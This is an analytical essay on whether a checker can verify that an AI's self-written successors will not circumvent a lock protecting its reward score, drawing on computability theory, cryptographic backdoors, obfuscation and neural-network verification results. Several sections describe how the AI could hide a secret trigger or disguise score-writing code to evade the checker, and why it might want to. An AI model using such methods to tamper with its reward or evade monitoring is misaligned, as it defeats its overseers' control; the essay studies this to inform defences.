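### Why lock a mind that has no wish to escape?

The advice to remove the wish comes largely too late for makers who installed L because they could not rule out that M wanted a higher score. They would have had little need for L if they could have built an M that cared only about parcels, so the advice asks them to do something they have already failed to do. The most they can expect is to weaken the wish, which would leave C with fewer deliberate attempts to catch.

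But some minds might choose a lock while they still endorse what it protects. In the 2021 analysis by Everitt and colleagues, an agent that judges by its current reward function, and foresees that changing it would alter its later behaviour, has an incentive to preserve it. Such an M would welcome L as protection against accidents, other programs and its own future mistakes.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show why a mind might worry about its future mistakes. The 2016 theorem assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. They consider an agent whose choices may each fall short of the best by a small amount ε. With a discount factor γ, the value that such an agent may have lost after *t* steps of possible self-modification is at most

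ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have gained. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the limit reaches the ceiling at step 67. The loss can grow because discounting makes distant harm look small. A change that will ruin the agent's performance in 60 steps costs almost nothing by today's reckoning, so it can slip through as a minor error, and its full cost appears only later.

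This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate so badly. They also find that the loss does not grow this way if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor. An M that knows it sometimes chooses badly therefore has a reason to put its reward system out of its reach while it still values parcels.

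However, L protects only the reward system. M could leave that system alone but make a poor change to how it plans or how it interprets its score, and end up wanting what the lock withholds. This changed mind, rather than the one that endorsed L, would then write the offspring. Extending L to every part of M that could change this way would also prevent M from improving itself. Tětek and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to define self-modification for an agent that is part of its environment, much as Armstrong found with subagents.

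The earlier M can still do something about its successor's motives. While it endorses the lock, it can tell the makers about any routes round L it has noticed and help them design C. It can also agree to put C, like L, beyond its own power to change, while it still wants C to refuse whatever a later M might write.

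## Whether it helps that real minds are finite

M's offspring will run on real computers, which have finite memory. The proof that no checker can judge every Q_T assumes unlimited memory, so the makers might object that it doesn't apply to real machines.

Suppose Q runs on a computer with *n* bits of memory, counting every part that can store anything. The computer has 2ⁿ possible states. If chance plays no part and nothing comes in from outside, each state determines the next. Within 2ⁿ steps, Q must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it can only repeat itself. C can therefore run Q for 2ⁿ steps and learn everything Q will ever do. If the warehouse affects Q, C can treat the two as one system, as long as the warehouse also has finitely many states and the makers have described it completely.

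The objection is correct for any single machine in a setting like this. Neither Rice's theorem nor the halting proof applies, and C can identify harmless offspring as well as those that are a way round the lock. C could even classify the Q_T that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture without anyone settling the conjecture, because on a real computer the search eventually runs out of memory.

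Going through every state of even a small memory would take C too long. A memory of 256 bits, enough to store 32 letters, has about 10⁷⁷ states. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, C would need nearly 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

Q would also take an extremely long time to reach most of those states. If the warehouse has a closing date, C needs to simulate Q only until then. But C must know what Q will encounter before that date, and there may be far too many possibilities to try.

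### Too many inputs to try

Suppose every parcel carries a 256-bit code. Q feeds the code into a *circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that combines the bits into a single output. Q plans the parcel's route if the output is 0 and writes to M's score if it is 1. Q processes each code in an instant and always finishes, but it is harmless only if no code makes the circuit output 1. Trying every code at 10¹⁸ a second would again take nearly 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

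Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is *NP-complete*. If the answer is yes, a single code proves it and can be checked quickly. Every other problem with quickly checkable yes answers can be translated into a problem about circuits, so a fast method for all circuits would solve all those problems too. Here "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most researchers believe that none does. If they are right, no fast C can be both sound and complete, even for offspring as simple as this Q. Clearing an innocent offspring is again harder than exposing a guilty one, since no single code can show that all the others are safe.

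This result concerns the worst case, and it rules out less for the makers than the figure of 10⁵¹ years suggests. That figure is the time one crude method would take. NP-completeness concerns how the required time grows as circuits get larger, so it implies nothing about circuits with exactly 256 inputs. It also doesn't show that a typical circuit is hard. C can easily see the answer for a circuit that outputs 1 whenever the first bit is 1, and engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to answer such questions for circuits with many more inputs.

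To exploit the hardness, M would need circuits that are usually hard but whose answers M knows. Cryptographers believe they can make such circuits, assuming that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical outputs. Assuming they exist is stronger than assuming that no fast method works for all circuits. Given a one-way function, cryptographers can build a generator G that stretches a random 256-bit code into a 512-bit number that no feasible computation can distinguish from a truly random one.

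M could apply this to the warehouse by writing a Q that runs G on each parcel's code and writes to the score if the result equals *v*, a 512-bit number in Q's text. M can choose *v* in two ways:

- M picks a secret code *s* and sets *v* = G(*s*). Q then circumvents the lock as soon as a parcel with the code *s* arrives.
- M picks *v* by tossing a coin 512 times. G can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible numbers, so the chance that any code leads to *v* is at most 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Q is almost certainly harmless.

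A feasible C that could tell these two offspring apart could also tell G's outputs from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption about G. C has Q's complete text, and Q always halts, but neither fact helps. C could still reject both versions because a route planner should not contain an instruction that writes to the score, so M would have to disguise that instruction as well.

### One finite machine and all finite machines

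Finiteness does not always make a question decidable. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved this in 1950 for first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations. He showed that no procedure can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether some finite collection of objects makes it true. An example of such a question is whether any finite, non-empty collection of parcels satisfies these three statements together: no parcel is heavier than itself; if one parcel is heavier than a second and the second is heavier than a third, the first is heavier than the third; and every parcel is heavier than some parcel. In this case the answer is no, because one parcel would have to be the lightest.

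The usual proof uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine T, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of T, with objects standing for moments and squares of T's tape. Some finite collection of objects satisfies the sentence if and only if T halts.

Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, give a computer-checked proof of the theorem. They start from a puzzle about matching strings of symbols instead of from Turing machines. They also prove that the question is decidable for any one fixed, finite collection of objects, since a procedure can try all of the finitely many ways the relations could hold. The question is undecidable in general because nothing limits how many objects a collection may contain.

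The same contrast appears in the warehouse example. Suppose Q_T runs on a computer with *n* bits of memory and stops if T needs more. For any particular *n*, C can work out whether Q_T will ever write to the score. But asking whether Q_T would write to the score at some memory size is the same as asking whether T halts.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem against the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build only systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can certify any one finite structure by exhaustive search, but argues that a useful guarantee must hold for every possible finite hardware configuration, which no procedure can establish in general.

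This states the difference correctly, but the argument is inconsistent with it. Gumbau Mezquita counts a check on one bounded machine as a failure because its certificate "does not generalise", and treats a check of all configurations up to size *n*, for all *n*, as a check of every finite structure. The two are equivalent, but the makers do not need to cover all *n*. If the warehouse's computers hold N bits between them, C has to cover only machines of up to N bits, and that question is decidable.

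Gumbau Mezquita asks for more because a system may modify itself into a new configuration. But a mind doesn't gain memory by rewriting its program. Every program its computer can hold is already among the computer's possible states, so a check that covers all those states also covers every self-modification. The class of all finite machines becomes relevant only if an offspring can keep acquiring hardware beyond any limit the makers can name. An offspring with access to outside networks comes closer to this, but the makers' main difficulty would then be that they lacked a full description of its surroundings.

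The same reply applies to the preprint's other main result, that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system's safety will survive its next self-modification. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which requires machines with unlimited memory.

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about the computation required is stronger. He argues that even for a single finite environment, checking some safety specifications is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The preprint mistakenly calls this an "explosion of memory". Problems in PSPACE need only modest memory by definition, but the time needed to solve them may grow exponentially. For example, C's exhaustive check of an *n*-bit computer needs *n* bits to hold Q's state and about *n* more to count the steps, but the count may run to 2ⁿ.

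The preprint uses the example of chess, which it estimates has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Working backwards from the final positions would give the best move in each, but nobody could finish the calculation. That limit implies little about particular cases, since a player can spot a checkmate in one move without solving the game.

### What scrambled code can hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. M might use it to disguise both the instruction that writes to the score and the test that triggers it. The ideal form is a *virtual black box*, which *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) loosely explains as requiring that we could do anything we can do with the obfuscated program by running the original without seeing inside it. If M could achieve this for every Q, having Q's full text would help C no more than feeding codes to Q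 and watching the results.

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for all programs. Two small programs show the idea:

1. A *lock-box* program contains a secret password and a secret reply, and gives the reply only when someone enters the password.
2. A *tester* program contains the same two secrets. It takes the text of any program as input, runs that program on the password, and prints 1 if it gets the reply.

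Anyone who has the text of the lock-box program, however scrambled, can feed it to the tester and get a 1, but someone who can only run the two programs has no text to feed in and would have to guess the secrets. The text therefore always reveals something that running the programs would not. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the negative result to obfuscated programs that are quantum states.

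This helps C only a little. The theorem rules out a method that hides everything about every program, but C may still be unable to find what it needs in the program M has submitted. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) notes that researchers have shown how to hide some narrow classes of functions in the black-box sense. These include point functions, which single out exactly one input, as a test for one secret parcel code does.

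*Indistinguishability obfuscation* offers a weaker guarantee for programs in general. If two programs of about the same size behave identically, no feasible computation can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) mentions a crude way to achieve this, which is to replace each program with a complete table of its answers. Programs that behave identically have identical tables, but a table for 256-bit codes would need about 10⁷⁷ rows.

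Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to get the guarantee without such a table for all circuits of polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. Their proof relies on four assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. Such methods are harder to use on everyday software because, according to *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation*, they often rely on abstract models that are remote from real programs.

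Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* that if the weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, can be achieved for all circuits, then some versions of the stronger black-box ideal fail for broad families of programs, including many encryption algorithms.

By itself, indistinguishability obfuscation hides little of the information C needs. It applies only to pairs of programs that behave identically, so under the effect definition either both circumvent the lock or neither does, apart from differences in timing. C would lose clues about how M wrote Q, which matter more if the makers want to know M's intention. But a harmless offspring and one that circumvents the lock may differ on only one code out of 10⁷⁷, and obfuscation can help hide a difference that small.

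### When a defender can spot the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a function behave differently on a secret input, the *trigger*. With M as the attacker and C as the defender, the game goes as follows:

1. M chooses a normal function *f*, which answers 0 or 1 to every input, and decides how often each input turns up.
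2. Chance selects one of these inputs as the trigger.
3. M produces a second function *f*\*, which differs from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. C receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger. It has the function's complete description and must say which case it is in.

Here C inspects each input as it arrives instead of approving Q in advance. Its chance of winning depends on how varied the functions available to M are. The standard measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If C has unlimited computing power, it can win almost every time as long as ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If ε is not that small, M can prevent C from winning that reliably.

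C wins by learning what the function ought to do. It collects the function's answers on a random sample of inputs, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains none of the changed answers. It uses these answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the function's actual answer differs from the result. The method works because M can alter so few answers that the change doesn't fit the function's general pattern.

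With unlimited computing power, C can use a learning method that takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast C can also win, for small enough ε, whenever a fast method exists for learning the functions. C needs no learning for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions about single bits of the input, if all inputs are equally likely. It can count the questions instead, because a rare trigger requires an unusually long series that ordinary inputs seldom reach.

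For polynomial-size circuits in general, a fast C does no better than tossing a coin, by any useful margin. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and its proof shows how a guarantee about identical programs can conceal a difference:

1. Let *f* use a secret key to compute a random-looking 0 or 1 for each input, and obfuscate it.
2. Replace the key with a *punctured* key, which works on every input except the trigger, and store the trigger's correct answer separately. The program behaves exactly as before, so the obfuscation hides the replacement.
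3. Reverse the stored answer. The punctured key gives C no feasible way to work out what the answer should have been, so C can't tell that it is now wrong.

The proof depends on C not recognising a wrong answer. If a trigger makes Q write to the score, a guard that watches for such writes can block it without knowing the input was a trigger. The result is more troubling if the trigger makes Q do something that looks like ordinary work, such as sending a robot past the scanner with a parcel it has already delivered.

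The warehouse also differs from the game in two ways, one that makes detection harder and one that may make it easier. M could choose its own trigger, which Christiano and colleagues forbid because it would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to insert. But the makers may know how M built Q, whereas C in the game sees only the finished function. In the construction above, C could easily detect the trigger if it had the original key.

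A C that must approve Q before seeing any particular input faces a harder task. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient observer can detect. For some training methods, this holds even if the observer has a complete description of the model and its training data. The paper therefore recommends looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. One is to add random noise to the model's inputs, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will alter those inputs.

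How M makes its offspring also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training process that installs such a backdoor must have learned the hidden condition from those examples, so a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same process and learn the condition too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted the defender's reconstruction.

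This helps C less than it might seem to. The defender can use the reconstructed condition to check whether a given input is a trigger, but a defender who has the model can already do that by running it on the input. Kaneko distinguishes this check from detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover an M that writes its offspring's code or sets its internal values directly.

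### Whether M has to be abler than C

These limits matter even if M is no more capable than C. In the example with the generator G, M chooses a code at random and runs G once, which a small computer can do in a fraction of a second. C must then find a weakness in G or search through 2²⁵⁶ codes. If C becomes faster, M can use a longer code, since each extra bit adds almost no work for M but doubles C's search.

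M's advantage comes from having a secret, which the makers can try to take away. If they record everything M computes, including its random choices, they will have the code too. They could also require M to explain where *v* came from. An honest M could take *v* from the digits of pi, as cryptographers sometimes do to show that the constants in their designs hide nothing, and C could confirm this quickly. An M that started from a secret code could not give such an explanation.

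The cryptographic results also do not make every unintended circumvention hard to find. A search like the one that produced Eurisko's H59 is unlikely to find a punctured key by chance. Christiano and colleagues likewise doubt that ordinary training would produce their construction, although they find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense. If the code is merely complicated, a more capable C has an advantage, because better methods of analysis may reveal what a weaker checker would miss.

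If M knows some cryptography, C may be unable to read what M has written, even with extra computing power. In that case, C can only refuse whatever it can't follow.

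## How many harmless creations a safe checker must refuse

A checker that refuses whatever it can't analyze will refuse some harmless offspring along with the harmful ones. C would be sound if it refused everything, so the dispute is over how many harmless offspring it must refuse. The halting proof already implies that it must refuse some, and a simpler argument identifies a particular one that C can't approve.

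### An offspring that consults its own checker

Suppose that C is sound and that M has its text. M writes an offspring D that works as follows:

1. Plan the next delivery route.
2. Run one more step of C, with D's own text as the input.
3. If C has approved D, run the helper that writes to M's score. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If C ever approved D, D would run the helper and get round the lock. A sound C approves no such offspring, so it doesn't approve D. But without C's approval, D never runs the helper and goes on planning routes, so C has failed to approve a harmless offspring. The argument doesn't depend on how C works, so a better checker would also fail to approve a harmless offspring built in the same way.

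It may seem that D would have to contain a complete copy of its own text, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. A program can avoid this by storing part of its text and rebuilding the rest. The same trick works in English:

Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the whole line, including the instruction. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that any program can obtain its own text in a similar way.

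If the makers are sure that C is sound, they can use the argument about D to conclude that D is harmless and add it to a list of exceptions. The resulting checker, C₂, approves D and otherwise agrees with C. C₂ is also sound, because D consults C, which still doesn't approve it. But M can now write D₂, which consults C₂, and C₂ can't approve D₂. Adding D₂ to the list produces C₃, and M can then write D₃. A general rule for approving such offspring fails for the same reason, because M can write an offspring that consults the checker using that rule. C also can't approve D on the grounds that C is sound, because D would then run the helper and C would not be sound.

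M can build D only if an offspring can run C. If every offspring had to fit on a small computer and C needed a large one, M could not build D. So D doesn't contradict the finding that a checker with enough time and memory can judge every program on a given finite machine.

### Losing a program and losing what it does

M loses very little when C refuses D, because C can instead approve an ordinary route planner that plans the same routes. C refuses a particular text, and another text may behave the same way.

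For some locks, C can refuse many texts without giving up any harmless behaviour. Suppose L forbids only one recognisable event, an outside write to the score. C could insist that every offspring run inside a guard, a small program that carries out all the offspring's instructions except writes to the score. Every harmless offspring has a guarded version that does the same things slightly more slowly. A guarded D would plan routes whatever C decided. But the guard would not stop the robot that carries the same parcel past the scanner, and it would have to cover every program the offspring started elsewhere.

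Under other locks, C must refuse every program that has a certain harmless behaviour, not just some of them. Suppose the makers installed L to keep deliveries going, and count a planner as harmless exactly when it answers every order with a number, such as the number of a van. If C always reaches a verdict, we can go through all possible programs and list the planners it approves as P₁, P₂, P₃, .... Let E be a planner that answers order *n* by running Pₙ on that order and adding 1 to the result. Because C is sound, every Pₙ answers every order, so E does too and is therefore harmless. But E's answer to order *n* always differs from Pₙ's, so no approved planner behaves as E does.

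Nobody needs a planner as strange as E, but the same argument has a more troubling consequence for general-purpose minds, which ought to be able to run any approved planner on request. If C approved a program that could do this, M could turn it into E by adding 1 to its answers. C would therefore have to refuse either the program or that trivial change to it.

Neither argument shows how many offspring C must refuse. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) tries to put a lower limit on how many aligned systems a sound checker must refuse. Her simplest systems receive a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above a threshold θ. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same results for an aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06, so a sound checker that relied on them would have to refuse both.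 Agarwal proves that *n* tests can leave a sound checker refusing aligned systems across a range of θ at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide.

The proof puts the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in the worst place for the chosen tests. When the boundary's location is known, a single test at 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system except one with θ exactly 0.05. A checker with access to the program could read θ directly. The limit therefore measures what a checker loses by relying on badly placed tests, and it has little bearing on a C that has Q's text.

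### Checkers that refuse harmless programs every day

Programmers already put up with sound checkers that refuse harmless programs. A *type checker* examines a program before it runs, to prevent errors such as adding a number to a word. For example, a program might use the number 3 if 1 equals 1 and the word "three" otherwise, then add 4. It always produces 7, but many type checkers refuse it because they require both alternatives to be numbers and don't work out which one the program will use. The programmer deletes the unused alternative and runs the checker again.

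Linux applies a stricter check to small programs that users load into its kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs use a format called eBPF, a descendant of the packet filters to which Necula and Lee applied proof-carrying code. The eBPF verifier follows the paths a program might take and refuses the program unless it can establish that every memory access is permitted and that the program will finish. Until 2019 it refused any program with a loop, even one that repeated a harmless step ten times. Newer versions accept loops if they can confirm that the loops end, but they still refuse a program if checking it would mean examining more than a million instructions.

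The verifier's history shows that better analysis can help a checker refuse fewer harmless programs, but also that a checker designed to be sound may still be unsound. In 2021 a security researcher took full control of a Linux machine by exploiting an error in how the verifier tracked the possible values of a number.

Some checkers refuse a program only until somebody supplies a proof. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, did what its specification required. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 11, plus another 9 for research and tools that later projects could reuse. The kernel behaved the same before and after the proof, but a checker that demanded one would have refused it until the proof was finished.

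### How large a neural network a checker can follow

Many of M's most useful offspring might be neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical parameters set by training. Checkers for such networks usually work with ranges of values, which can lead them to refuse something harmless, as a simple program shows. Suppose Q is allowed to write only to memory cells 1000 to 1999, and it writes to cell 1500 + *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1000. It always writes to cell 1500. But a checker that tracks only ranges calculates that 1500 + *x* is between 1500 and 2500. Subtracting a value between 0 and 1000 then gives a range of 500 to 2500, which includes forbidden cells, so the checker refuses Q.

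The checker can approve Q if it splits the problem into smaller ranges of *x*. When it considers *x* from 0 to 100, then from 100 to 200, and so on, each case gives a range of 1400 to 1600. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this general kind can make "stupid mistakes" because their ranges are too wide, but work well in practice.

Agarwal tested a range-based method on a network with two inputs and 32 internal units. The network's output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The method confirmed this for a smaller square covering 49 per cent of the region, but not for one covering 64 per cent. This is weak evidence about what sound checkers must refuse, because Agarwal did not split the squares into smaller pieces. The network was also right on only 95 per cent of a grid of points, so the property may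 not have held throughout the region.

A yearly competition gives a better idea of what the tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each task pairs a network with a property, for instance that small changes to a picture will not change the label the network gives it. A tool can prove the property, find a violation or give no verdict. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool scores better by giving no verdict unless the verdict is almost certain to be correct.

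The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled every case on some sets of tasks, so on those sets we can count the true properties that a weaker tool failed to prove. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a violation and then tries to prove the property from ranges, without splitting the problem.

| Networks | Parameters | Properties that hold | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
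| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 161 | 418 |
| Networks from earlier contests, some rewritten | 13,000 to 625,000 | 96 | 28 | 96 |

If SuperSimple were C, it would refuse between 61 and 71 per cent of these harmless cases, while α,β-CROWN would refuse none. Most of the refusals therefore came from the weakness of the checker, and no theorem required them. The last row also shows that refusal can depend on how a network is written. It includes networks that a program called Relusplitter had rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their behaviour.

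The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the properties set for this network, but each property concerned small changes to one picture, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. The tool did worse on two vision transformers, which use the same type of design as today's language models. Although these networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters, the tool proved only 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. The people who set these tasks had removed the easiest ones, so the result understates what the tool can do.

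Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. This may be a real advance, but the score can't confirm it. The people who set the tasks had removed nearly all the cases with known violations, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT incurred ten penalties elsewhere, and even α,β-CROWN incurred one. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of the properties they report as verified.

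A reward lock needs a property that holds in every situation an offspring might meet, not just for inputs close to one picture. In the competition's closest tasks, tools had to determine whether a safety rule for a control system held in every state within set limits. The best tools settled all 12, but the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters and the systems had between two and six variables. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A C that relied on these tools could approve small controllers but would have to refuse any offspring that resembled a modern language model.

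### Can a useful mind stay within a checkable class?

Melo and colleagues think that engineers can avoid the undecidability results by building AI systems from proven parts and making sure the systems halt. The history of eBPF gives this view some support, because programmers do useful work within its limits, which have loosened as the verifier has improved. Agarwal also considers complete verification practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. M could build many helpers that way, but a successor with all of M's abilities is a much harder case.

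Gumbau Mezquita argues that no general mind can stay within such a class, and calls this the *safety–generality dichotomy*. He starts from his result that no algorithm can tell in general whether safety will survive the next self-modification. He concludes that a procedure can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and argues that such a system is no longer general.

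The conclusion does not follow, because a result about all self-modifying systems does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Suppose an offspring adds one new route to its list every night, using a fixed procedure that never touches the score. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof about the procedure covers every future night. Gumbau Mezquita considers a similar case, in which self-modification is restricted to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. He accepts that his result may not apply there, although the system would lose some of its ability to improve itself.

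The main disagreement is over how much ability a mind loses when it is held to a fixed list of permitted changes. A mind that keeps learning may discover a method of planning that the makers didn't foresee when they drew up the list. C would have to refuse the method until the makers extended the list, and each extension would require them to trust something new. A fixed list therefore suits a mind whose work changes slowly much better than one that makes its own discoveries, and getting a mind that makes discoveries is probably the reason for wanting M to build offspring.

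The competition's report includes a small example of a more able network being harder to check. It covers three pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard and a wider version, and 10,000 properties for each classifier. In one pair, the wider network labelled 85.4 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for the standard one. But the share of pictures for which α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would survive small changes fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent. The number of properties still unsettled after 1,000 seconds more than doubled, from 658 to 1,433. In the other two pairs, the provable share didn't fall by more than a percentage point, and in one of them the wider network did slightly better on both percentages. These results therefore don't suggest that greater ability always makes a network harder to check.

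Gumbau Mezquita also maintains that a verifier adds no trust if it rejects systems whose observed behaviour was entirely correct. For a reward lock, this confuses refusing a harmless creation with approving a harmful one. A checker C that refuses D, or a network it can't analyse, may still be right every time it approves something, and the makers depend on its approvals.

### What refusal costs the creator

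The makers have good reason to refuse far more offspring than they need to. Suppose they gain V from a harmless offspring and lose H from one that gets round the lock. They do better to refuse Q whenever the chance that it gets round the lock exceeds V/(V + H). If V is one day's deliveries and H is 9,999 days' deliveries, they should refuse Q once that chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. Nearly all the offspring they refused at that level of risk would be harmless.

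Much of the loss from these refusals falls on M. If a road closes and C refuses M's new planner, M must deliver late or write a simpler planner that finds worse routes. If C refuses a successor that would have corrected M's mistakes, M will keep making them. A mind might also want to create another mind for company or to continue a project it cares about, and a count of lost deliveries would leave that out. Makers who think M's interests matter should include them in V, which would raise the level of risk they accept.

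Refusals can also give M a reason to get round C, even if it has no reason to get round L. An M that cares only about parcels is in this position if C keeps refusing planners that would deliver more of them. It might disguise a harmless planner as something C approves, or move work to a computer that C doesn't cover. Offspring that got past C could then get round L by accident.

The makers can reduce this pressure by explaining each refusal and letting M appeal to a slower checker. C could run something like SuperSimple first and send whatever it couldn't prove to something like α,β-CROWN. The combination would be sound if both checkers were, and it would have approved every harmless case on the tasks in the table.

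Building a second checker may also be getting easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. In the main part of the competition, Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors, while the winner settled 3,164. If M offered to write such a checker for its own offspring, the makers would need that checker to produce proofs they could verify without M's help.

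## What the code shows and what behaviour shows

Proofs about large offspring are hard to find, so the makers may want a quicker test. They could require every offspring to contain a copy of L and have C search each offspring's code for it. The search always finishes, but an offspring can contain L without ever running it.

### Four offspring and a search for the lock

Suppose that M submits four programs.

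| Offspring | Copy of L | What it does | Gets round the lock? | Verdict of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Present, and checks every write | Plans routes | No | Approve |
| Scheduler | Present, but never runs | Writes to M's score each evening | Yes | Approve |
| Label printer | Absent | Sends addresses to a printer | No | Refuse |
| Helper | Absent | Writes to M's score from another computer | Yes | Refuse |

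The search is wrong about the scheduler and the label printer, so it is neither sound nor complete. M can easily correct the mistake about the label printer by pasting L into the printer's text, which doesn't change the labels. But M could get the helper approved in the same way.

A trial run would do better here. If C ran all four in a simulated warehouse for a week, it would see the scheduler and the helper write to the score and find nothing wrong with the other two. But a scheduler that waited until the eighth day to write to the score would pass the trial.

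### Properties of how a program works

The makers might ask a more careful question about the code, such as whether Q calls L before every write. A text search can't answer this, because the answer depends on what happens when Q runs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover the question, because two planners can produce the same routes even if only one of them ever calls L.

Andrea Asperti's *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008) extends Rice's theorem to some *intensional* properties, which concern how a program computes its answers as well as what they are. Asperti considers sets of programs called *complexity cliques*. If a program belongs to a clique, so does every program that computes the same function and whose running time grows at the same rate. No procedure can decide which programs belong to a clique, unless the clique contains all programs or none. For example, no procedure can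 pick out exactly those programs that sort a list of *n* items in a time that grows in proportion to *n* log *n*.

Rice's theorem does not cover speed, and this partly fills that gap. But Asperti's result concerns how running time grows, and a helper that takes a second may have the same growth rate as one that takes an hour. If the score closes at midnight, the makers still need the direct proof about Q_T to show that the question is undecidable.

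*A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends the approach to other features of a computation, such as events that can happen while a program runs without affecting its output. Fox's example of a machine that briefly stores a secret in its memory is a similar case. The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must be preserved when some of the program's inputs are fixed in advance, and when the program is run inside a suitable interpreter. Some features, including the number of different variables a program uses, don't meet both conditions, so the makers can't assume that the theorem covers whatever they want to know about L.

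The halting problem also applies to whether Q always calls L. Q can be written to pass its writes through L while it simulates a Turing machine T, and to skip L once T has halted. This Q always calls L if and only if T never halts, so no procedure can answer the question for every Q.

Where the theorem of Baldan and colleagues does apply, if C always reaches a verdict and refuses every program that behaves like the helper, it must also refuse at least one version of every harmless program, however simple its behaviour. The offspring D, which ran C on itself, was one harmless program that C couldn't approve. The theorem guarantees that there are others for every harmless task.

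### The precedent of computer viruses

Research on computer viruses is the closest worked-out precedent. A virus is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, so a virus detector also has to judge a program by what it makes. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, the computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984) asks separately whether a detector could identify viruses by their appearance, meaning their text, and whether it could identify them by their behaviour.

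His proof about appearance resembles the one about an offspring that computes C's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus".

A similar proof uses two versions of one virus, each of which runs a procedure meant to decide whether the two are equivalent. If the procedure returns yes, one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it returns no, neither prints anything, and they behave identically. The procedure is wrong in both cases, so the makers can't have one that decides, for every rewritten version of L, whether it still does what L does.

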